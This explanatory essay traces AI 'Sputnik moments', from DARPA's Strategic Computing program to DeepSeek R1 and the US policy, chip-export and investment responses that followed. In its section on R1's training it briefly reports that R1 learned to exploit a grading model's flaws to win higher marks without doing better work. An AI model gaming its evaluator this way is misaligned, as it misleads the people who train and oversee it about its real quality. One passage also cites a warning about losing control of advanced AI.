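In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers with human intelligence. The United States still led in almost every important area of computing, but Japanese companies had overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade, and Japanese cars were selling well in America. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, said that when he heard about the project he "got on the horn and started screaming."

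As after Sputnik, people used the alarm to promote plans they already had. Robert Kahn, IPTO's director since 1979, had taken the job on condition that his budget would grow, and he already believed that chips, computer design and AI were ready for major advances. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, came to think that the Japanese project was not a major threat, but Roland and Shiman write that it gave him "a potent political lever" for getting money out of Congress. Unlike Sputnik, which was already in orbit when Americans heard of it, the Fifth Generation computer was only a plan.

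In a September 1982 proposal, Kahn asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years, on top of existing programs. He warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

Kahn wanted most of the money for research and trusted that uses would follow. Cooper doubted that Congress would pay for anything so vague, and wanted specific military products with dates attached. The program that DARPA announced in 1983, called Strategic Computing, tried to do both. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years and promised computers that could see, understand speech and reason. It chose three demonstrations:

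- *Air Force.* An electronic assistant for pilots.
- *Army.* A land vehicle that could drive itself.
- *Navy.* A system to help manage battles.

These goals were in one respect more ambitious than Apollo's. The Moon landing was mainly an enormous engineering project based on science already understood, while Strategic Computing depended on discoveries that nobody had made and that setting dates for the machines could not guarantee.

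The program quickly enlarged the whole field. Figures from the National Research Council allow a breakdown of federal spending on AI research:

| Type of spending | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44 million | $86 million |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | $13 million | $73 million |
| Strategic Computing | $49 million | $115 million |
| Total | $106 million | $274 million |

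About 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry. Of the 30 main contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defense companies, so the program mostly strengthened firms that already worked for the Pentagon.

### What the two countries got

By 1993 Strategic Computing had not produced the machine intelligence it promised. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones for its military demonstrations. Expert systems were useful for some narrow jobs but could fail when knowledge or working practices changed even slightly. Companies also built expensive computers to run LISP, the programming language McCarthy had developed for AI, but cheaper general-purpose workstations, especially from Sun Microsystems, soon destroyed that market.

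DARPA had also helped to create the workstations. Its separate program on chip design funded the Stanford project that grew into Sun, and universities using DARPA grants accounted for 80% of Sun's sales in its first year. The agency paid for both the specialized AI machines and the ordinary computers that replaced them, and supporting competing approaches gave it some protection from its own mistakes.

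Speech research was more successful than it had been in the 1970s. This time DARPA and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance, and teams from universities and companies compared their systems every year. The best methods spread quickly into commercial products, though some critics thought the shared tests discouraged unusual ideas. DARPA's leaders also continued the work on faster computers and moved it into a new program called high performance computing.

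Japan's main project ended in 1992, also without producing a thinking machine. Its engineers had built working computers that ran many processors in parallel to draw logical conclusions, but companies found few uses for them. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that special machines were hard to justify. The ministry gave the software away. The project trained many researchers, but it never became the threat that American officials had described to Congress.

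Both governments had also missed a larger change in computing. Apple introduced a popular personal computer in 1977, and IBM followed in 1981. Roland and Shiman note that companies competing in this new market eventually spent far more on research than the billion dollars that went to Strategic Computing, and that Kahn had not foreseen this.

### From desert races to the AI programs of today

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004, this time offering a prize of $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course fastest. Because DARPA paid only for success, the teams had to find most of the development money themselves. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race in October 2005, and five vehicles completed the 132-mile course. Stanford's car won in just under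 seven hours, and its team leader, Sebastian Thrun, later started Google's self-driving car project.

DARPA (2018) announced a $2 billion campaign to produce a third wave of AI. It described the rule-based programs of the 1960s as the "first wave" and the learning systems it had supported since the 1990s as the second. The sum was modest by the standards of government research. *DARPA AI Strategy* (Highnam, 2018) puts the agency's annual budget at $3.4 billion, about 3% of the president's request for federal research and development.

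DARPA now works on problems that companies may neglect, such as making AI explain its decisions and protecting it from attack. In 2025 it finished the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43. The contest relied partly on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By 2025 DARPA depended on companies for the most capable AI, a change from the 1960s, when universities relied on ARPA for powerful computers. Another program, expMath, began in 2025 and aims to build AI to help mathematicians develop proofs.

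DARPA's budget for fiscal 2026 is $4.3 billion, shared among about 250 programs in fields from biology to aircraft, and only part of it goes to AI. The whole budget equals about 4% of private investment in American AI in 2024, which Stanford's AI Index put at about $109 billion and which has grown since. The agency can still start a neglected line of research or set a useful challenge, but it can't pay for the field as it did in the 1960s.

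### Whether AI descends from Sputnik

Defense Media Network claims that DARPA, within a few years of its start in 1958, was central to laying some of AI's groundwork. The record supports this. Sputnik led to the creation of ARPA, which set up IPTO, which turned a few small AI projects into a large academic field. From the 1960s through the 1990s, DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research. Graduates in the field went on to teach at other universities and found companies.

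AI research began before Sputnik. The Dartmouth workshop took place more than a year before the launch, and the Air Force and Navy were already paying for Newell and Simon's work. The two services would probably have continued to do so without ARPA, though nothing in their earlier grants suggests that they would have built whole research centers.

ARPA has influenced today's AI less directly than it influenced the AI of the 1960s. Frontier models use neural networks, which learn from data, while most of IPTO's early projects relied on rules that people wrote. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want Pentagon money. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. ARPA did contribute indirectly to these models, because they learn largely from text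 on the internet, which grew out of a computer network that IPTO built to connect its research centers.

Computing was not part of ARPA's plan in 1958. It became important to the agency only later, when Ruina wanted a subject that no military service had claimed and Licklider arrived with his own ideas about what computers were for.

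## From AlphaGo to DeepSeek: how AI events came to be called Sputnik moments

The first AI event to become widely known as a Sputnik moment was a company's achievement, and it alarmed China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor who had run Google's business in China, argued in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that AlphaGo had given China its Sputnik moment.

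Two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) also dates the top leadership's close attention to AI from 2017. But governments seldom draft a national plan in two months, so the match more likely helped officials who were already working on one, much as Sputnik helped Americans who had older proposals.

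Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. Nine years later, *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls the 2030 goal "a fixture of practically every Congressional briefing" on Chinese AI. Still, the plan was only a statement of intent, like Japan's Fifth Generation project. Chinese companies such as Alibaba later released models that anyone could test, but none alarmed Americans as much as DeepSeek's.

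### DeepSeek V3

In December 2024, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released an open-weight language model called V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company's engineers trained it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word).

This saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. Much of the model consists of many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The other experts do nothing for that token, so the chips perform far fewer operations than they would for an ordinary model of the same size.

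A router can keep choosing the same experts, which overloads some chips while others sit idle. To counter this, DeepSeek's engineers added a small adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the system lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is faster but less precise. Google researchers had published a large model with the same basic expert design several years earlier.

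DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800 less capable than its best chips so that it could legally sell the chip in China. RUSI notes that DeepSeek got its H800s before October 2023, when the United States restricted that chip too.

### How R1 learned to reason

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3 further. R1 writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI had shown a model with this ability, o1, four months earlier but had kept its training method secret. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described R1's training method in detail.

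The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training makes successful ones more likely. The engineers used problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with one numerical answer or a piece of code that must pass certain tests. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. The system gave each solution a reward and compared it with the rewards for the whole group:

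advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce solutions like the right ones. If only one solution is right, its advantage rises to almost 3.9, so rare successes count for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

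This meant people did not have to write out sample solutions. During training, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps, often after writing "wait". But its solutions were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the engineers added thousands of readable examples and several more rounds of training.

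The method is harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, because no simple program can mark an essay. Another model has to do the marking, and Guo and colleagues found that R1 could learn to exploit that model's flaws and get higher marks without doing better work.

Their paper includes these comparisons with o1, in percent:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 91.8 | 90.8 |
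| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| Reasoning about a passage of text (DROP) | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 63.4 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because its staff could not easily use o1 in mainland China, so the two models may have been tested slightly differently. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* claimed that R1 matched and sometimes beat o1 at mathematics, code and reasoning, for 2% of the price. That is roughly fair for those subjects, but R1 answered far fewer factual questions correctly. These results date from early 2025, and newer models from both countries have long since overtaken R1 and o1.

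### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's low training cost attracted more attention than its test scores. The company calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips had worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
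| R1, all further training | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to the famous figure of about $5.6 million. The R1 figure comes from a later version of the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It is so low because most of the training had already been done for V3.

The V3 report says that its $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries and the price of the chips, so a competitor would have needed much more to build V3 from nothing. Like the Soviet record of Moon launches, the figure counts the attempt that worked and omits the ones before it, but DeepSeek disclosed the omission.

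The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. It concluded that V3's design "does not somehow evade previous scaling laws", although The Diplomat had claimed that DeepSeek's methods could "overcome scaling laws". DeepSeek's engineers were very efficient, but more computing power would still have given them a better model.

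### The market fall of 27 January

The stock market did not react until a month after V3's cost became public and a week after R1's release. In the week after that release, DeepSeek's free app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart. On Sunday 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted online, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the post the next morning, when traders already expected Nvidia's shares to fall by more than 10%.

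Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, taking nearly $600 billion off the company's market value in a single day, as Thorbecke (2026) recalled a year later in *Silicon Valley’s Uproar Elevates DeepSeek*. RUSI puts that day's loss for all American technology stocks at $1 trillion. The technical facts were already public, so the delay before the fall suggests that publicity moved investors at least as much as the facts did.

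According to RUSI, investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips than expected and that American companies would face stronger Chinese competition. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* questioned the first fear. Cheaper AI could attract so many new users that total demand for chips would rise, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Nvidia's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so it could have fallen just as far if an American startup had trained a cheap model.

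### The case for calling it a Sputnik moment

Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in a speech that people were calling DeepSeek AI's Sputnik moment. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that he presented it as a "wake-up call" for a country that could lose its lead. Lyndon Johnson, who led the Senate Democrats in 1957, had used Sputnik in much the same way. Schumer needed only to persuade his colleagues that the American lead was less safe than they had assumed. The evidence supported that claim, and it mattered little for his purpose whether China was ahead.

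The columnist Fareed Zakaria went further in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, calling the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". Few people in 1957 thought that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, so a Soviet satellite was little evidence of how advanced the rest of Soviet industry was. DeepSeek was a private company that had done well, and cheaply, in what Zakaria considered the most important technology for the future, despite years of American effort to keep the best chips out of China. He acknowledged that outsiders did not know exactly what the model had cost, or whether DeepSeek had used American models or had quiet help from its government.

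An essay in The Free Press also argued that the comparison "probably understates" the event, but its reason was how quickly software spreads. A country that loses a rocket may need a year to build another, while developers can copy a program to billions of phones almost at once. This is a good reason to expect a cheap model to reach more people than a satellite could, but a weaker reason to fear for America's position, because American companies could copy an open model as easily as anyone else.

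The Diplomat made the most specific case for the comparison. It argued that the United States had relied on its greater computing power and on export controls, but DeepSeek had come close to the best American models with fewer and weaker chips. It also argued that China was becoming the leader in open-weight models, which developers in other countries could adopt and build on. If so, Chinese influence could grow even while the best American models stayed ahead.

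### Why others rejected the label

Critics often pointed out that R1 could not do anything new. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, while R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had already released. RUSI adds that Western companies had already experimented with many of DeepSeek's techniques. The writer Kenan Malik made much the same point in his Observer column. *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (Malik, 2025) cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which DeepSeek's chatbot gave false answers 30% of the time and no answer 53% of the time, compared with averages of 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. DeepSeek gave fewer false answers largely because it answered less often, which Malik attributes to Chinese censorship.

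This objection is right about capability but understates the importance of cost. Malik himself thinks DeepSeek's real effect was on the economics of AI, because it cast doubt on the strategy of spending ever more on computing power. Finding a cheap way to do something familiar can matter more than being the first to do something new. The objection would also have applied to Sputnik to some extent, since John Foster Dulles said in 1957 that the satellite involved "no basic discovery".

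DeepSeek also differed from the Soviet space program in being private and open. CSIS emphasizes that Sputnik owed little to American resources, while DeepSeek's engineers used American chips and published their model for Americans to use. Soviet engineers worked in secret, whereas developers anywhere could run R1 and test DeepSeek's claims themselves, which made the model more convincing. CSIS also calls the release of several Chinese models that January "likely to be orchestrated" by the government, but it offers no evidence beyond the timing.

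R1 also lacked Sputnik's military significance, which came from the satellite's launch on an ICBM. A model that solves mathematics problems may have military uses, but R1 did not demonstrate any particular weapon. Americans had reason to worry about future Chinese military AI, but R1's release on 20 January 2025 did not suddenly make them more vulnerable.

The 2025 alarm also differed from that of 1957, which spread through Congress, the armed services and the newspapers. It began with investors, and the clearest measure of it is a fall in share prices. Malik argues that an American university could have released the same model to praise rather than tumult, and concludes that the analogy reveals more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. He is probably right that DeepSeek's nationality added to the panic, but investors worried about chip sales would have had reason to sell wherever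 the model came from. Neither alarm is good evidence that ordinary Americans were frightened.

The economist Daron Acemoglu was less dismissive of the alarm. Writing for Project Syndicate, he noted that some people had declared a Sputnik moment, and he said the American AI industry "arguably needed shaking up". He thought everyone could benefit if American companies and policymakers drew the right lessons.

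The disagreement is partly about what the phrase means. RUSI reserves it for China surpassing the United States, for instance by succeeding with brain-inspired AI or another approach that American companies have neglected. R1 fails that test. If a Sputnik moment means that a country comes to believe it is falling behind and mobilizes, R1 meets the first half of the definition, at least among investors and in the Senate. Whether it meets the second half depends on what governments and companies did next. CSIS takes a middle position and says R1 is not a Sputnik moment "yet".

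### What officials and internet users saw in the same chip

Liu and Widder compared how people in the two countries talked about DeepSeek in the months after its release. They collected American government texts and articles from Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, along with discussions on the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They then looked for the main story that each group told about the same physical things, such as the Nvidia chips that trained R1:

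| Source | What the chip stood for |
|---|---|
| American government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | Continuing dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips |

American officials took DeepSeek's success as evidence that too many chips were reaching China. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the export controls and asked whether restricted ones were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet, discussing the same chips, wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold China back. American supporters of controls could find support for their view in almost any outcome, since they could have said the controls were working if DeepSeek had failed.

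Internet users on both sides were less interested in national victory. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. Reddit users discussed the chip mainly as an investment.

Liu and Widder use these findings to describe a loop in which officials cite a race to justify spending and restrictions, these lead to data centers and new rules, and officials then cite the results as proof of the race. DeepSeek might have broken the loop by doing well with less computing power, but American officials responded by calling for more energy and faster construction.

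The study is good evidence that people fitted DeepSeek into stories they already believed, but weaker evidence about opinion in the two countries, because Reddit and Zhihu users are a self-selected group with an unusual interest in technology. Liu and Widder also claim that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". A study of what people say cannot establish that, since American and Chinese companies could be competing hard no matter how people talk about them.

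### How Chinese writers read the comparison

Chinese state media were readier to praise R1 than to call it a Sputnik moment. In February 2025 Xinhua described R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front and left the United States following. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, published that month in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhou (2025) wrote that the comparison was not necessarily malicious but reflected the Western media's taste for drama. He had asked DeepSeek's own model about the comparison and received advice to avoid "label-based narratives". Zhou treats this answer as a summary of online debate, but it is weak evidence of Chinese opinion. He also quotes a Chinese economist who saw the event as a victory of open models over closed ones rather than of China over the United States.

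Academic writers described the event in other ways. The Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025) does not mention Sputnik in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (roughly, "Technical Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the Age of AI"). Wang describes DeepSeek as a mass education in AI for the Chinese public and a "fright" for American markets. An editors' commentary in the *Beijing Cultural Review*, translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, contrasts DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach with an American one led by runaway tech capital.

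By July 2026 the official response had hardened. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejects the label as a product of "Cold War mentality" that treats every Chinese advance as a threat and so justifies confrontation. It prefers "DeepSeek Moment", by which it means a cheap breakthrough that China shares with the world, and traces this generosity to thousands of years of Chinese thought. The distinction has some basis, since DeepSeek did share its model freely. But the article weakens its case by listing hypersonic systems, which have obvious military uses, among China's recent breakthroughs.

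Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, has used a more extreme comparison. In September 2026 he wrote on his personal blog that he felt forced to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would develop the same technology anyway. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates his claim that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Most comments on Zhihu and other Chinese sites supported him. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. He was comparing AI to a race for a weapon, which is harder to give up than a race for prestige because coming second could be disastrous.

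### How DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 were received

A preview of V4, DeepSeek's next major model, appeared on 24 April 2026 after months of anticipation. DT Next's *AI Hegemony* reports that V4 wrote code significantly better than every other open model in tests by the company Vals AI. Across all tasks, it was about level with Kimi 2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released days earlier. Both trailed the best American models at coding, but the gap was narrowing.

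American companies were better prepared this time. Before V4's release, OpenAI and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means querying a rival's model millions of times and training a new model to imitate the answers. The White House made a similar accusation against Chinese organizations the day before the release. If the charge is true, V4 is weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers can do alone. DeepSeek had conceded that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them deliberately.

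Some commentators were as impressed as they had been in 2025. Daily Maverick's *The elephant in the room* (2026) called V4 "an even bigger deal" than R1, partly because several other Chinese companies were about to release strong models. It also said the Sputnik label had suited R1, but wrongly stated that R1 used Chinese chips. That mistake makes the comparison look closer than it was, because dependence on American hardware is one of the main differences between DeepSeek and the Soviet space program.

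According to Liu and Widder, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, people in Washington and Silicon Valley asked who was winning, as they had after each major Chinese release since R1. By then they had far less reason to be surprised that a Chinese company could build a strong model.

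## What governments and companies did after DeepSeek

A Sputnik moment must both alarm a country and cause it to mobilize. Within eleven months of Sputnik, Congress had authorized two new agencies and passed a federal education act. After DeepSeek released R1, President Trump acted mainly through executive orders, and companies supplied nearly all the money.

### Plans that came before the alarm

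The largest announcement came too early to be a response to the market fall. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, Trump hosted the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a venture to spend $500 billion of private money on American data centers over four years. A venture of that size could not have been arranged in a day, so it was not a response to R1's release either.

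Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January, four days before the market fell and before most investors had heard of DeepSeek. In it, he told his advisers to write a plan for keeping American dominance in AI. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* gives their deadline as 180 days. The White House published the plan, titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July, 181 days after the order.

Companies were also already expanding. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that financial year. On 24 January, Meta announced $60–65 billion of capital spending for 2025.

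### What the government did next

In the preamble to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The 28-page plan proposes about 90 actions, but Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, note that it is not formally binding. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025), the plan depends on removing rules that the White House believes slow AI down, including environmental ones. By contrast, Eisenhower and Congress responded to Sputnik by expanding the government.

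The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025, looks more like a Cold War program. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Department of Energy was to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data so that researchers could train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the system on one of them. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), set the goal of doubling the productivity of American research.

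Trump's order provided no new money. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the order depended on available funds and gave Congress no formal role. NASA also started mostly with existing staff, but Congress soon gave it far more money.

Federal research budgets fell, whereas they had grown in the late 1950s. The National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled in a year after Sputnik. For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut it from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress approved about $8.75 billion. Trump also signed an order in April 2025 to promote AI in schools, but the order had no budget of its own. By comparison, Mathieson puts the education act of 1958 at more than $1 billion, or around €9.6 billion today.

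Trump came closest to creating a new agency on 4 October 2026, twenty months after R1, when he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other serving officials. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that they have 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. They are also to consider how it could respond better to AI incidents under its existing powers. Five days earlier, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Only the wording changed, because the new term kept the old one's legal definition until Congress could consider another, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races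 ahead in AI*.

| | United States, 1957–1958 | United States, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency created | ARPA and NASA | Super Intelligence Force, a task force of serving officials |
| Law passed | Space act and education act | No comparable AI law by October 2026 |
| Public money | About $520 million for ARPA's first full year | No new money in the Genesis order; slightly less for the National Science Foundation |
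| Education | $183 million in 1959 under the education act | Order on AI in schools, without its own budget |
| Private money | Companies worked largely as government contractors | $720–740 billion planned by four companies for 2026 |

The legal difference matters because a president acting alone can undo an executive order. The House Republican Policy Committee, for example, describes Executive Order 14179 as a way to revoke or revise Biden administration measures on AI.

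### Selling chips to the rival

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export policy since R1. In April 2025 the administration blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

In December Trump offered China the H200, a much more powerful chip. A rule that followed in January 2026 told officials to consider each application separately instead of presuming a refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers.

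By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked for, but some 430 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

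Many of the approved chips never reached Chinese data centers. Beijing restricted imports to make its companies use domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration had moved a day earlier to limit chip sales to foreign data centers that planned to give Chinese companies remote access.

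The American response to Sputnik included nothing like selling a rival the equipment it most needs. Kessler defended controlled chip sales as a way to strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", presumably by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American products. His opponents also want the United States to win but think it should do so by denying China the chips, so officials who believe in a race can still disagree about which policy to choose.

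### What China did

China's main program, AI Plus, also predates R1. Premier Li Qiang introduced the phrase in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025, days before R1's release. In March 2025 it announced a larger state-backed fund, intended to attract about 1 trillion yuan over twenty years for AI and other new technologies.

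The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The figures understate China's investment because they leave out much of the money from state funds. But the gap would still be wide even with a generous estimate of that money.

Al Bayan also cites a finding by CSIS that American export controls disrupted China's access to advanced products but made its companies adopt Chinese chips faster. If that is right, the 2022 controls mobilized China more than DeepSeek mobilized the American government. The controls created a shortage that China had to fix, while R1 didn't cut American companies off from anything and gave them a free model to study.

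### Apollo beside a year of data centers

Apollo cost more than $300 billion in today's money, spread over more than a decade. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, more than twice Apollo's cost in a single year. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, a rate that would pass Apollo's whole cost in less than five months.

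The economy has also grown since the 1960s, so shares of national output make a fairer comparison. NASA's entire budget peaked at about 0.7% of output in 1966. The four companies' planned spending equals a little over 2% of American output in 2026, although they are building some of the data centers abroad and Amazon's figure includes warehouses.

These sums fund different kinds of effort. Congress paid for Apollo without expecting a financial return, and each rocket flew only once. Companies expect to rent out their data centers or use them to sell AI services, and investors may sell their shares if the revenue is slow to arrive. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest results. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion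 left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later.

The four companies are also competing with one another, and much of what they buy is the same equipment, bought to win customers from each other. Their combined budgets show how much computing power America is getting, but they are not evidence of a national decision to beat China. The companies would have strong reasons to build even if China had no AI industry, and Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, before R1 existed.

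### What DeepSeek changed

R1 could have influenced measures even if they were planned before its release. Much of the 1958 program also predated Sputnik, and the alarm over the satellite helped it overcome people who had been blocking it, such as the opponents of federal school aid. If R1 had a similar effect, some plans that had been stalled should have advanced after its release.

Few government or company actions can be clearly traced to DeepSeek. The clearest case is the release of open-weight models. Days after the market fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been on the wrong side of history about publishing its models. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, and the Action Plan also encouraged American companies to publish theirs. Another plausible effect is the H20 ban of April 2025, which lasted only three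 months, since DeepSeek had strengthened the case that even weakened chips were too good to sell to China.

R1 had its most visible effect on political argument. People who already wanted more data centers, fewer rules or tighter controls could now point to a well-known Chinese model.

### The race as an argument against regulation

At a summit in Paris two weeks after the market fall, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In March OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. The reasoning is that rules cause delays, and in a close race a delay could let China set the terms on which everyone uses AI. American companies face an added difficulty because each of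 the fifty states can write its own rules.

In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. Despite this argument, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department's newer task force is to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

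Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for the sake of argument that the two countries are racing, then asks whether dropping safeguards would make either of them safer. He thinks the policy rests on three assumptions:

- *A lead gained through speed will last.* Abiri answers that the gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
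- *Regulation slows companies down a great deal.* He replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites research in which environmental rules had little effect on competitiveness.
- *Being ahead adds more to security than safeguards do.* He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier at first, then biological weapons, and eventually to leave people unable to control advanced AI.

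The evidence for Abiri's first reply is good but limited. Al Bayan gives a gap of 2.7% for March 2026, so the gap had not reopened. But systems with similar test scores can differ more in how well they do real work, and a short lead could become a lasting one if AI starts to speed up its own development. Abiri's second reply is weaker because a factory that installs a filter is a poor guide to a company that must delay a model for safety tests.

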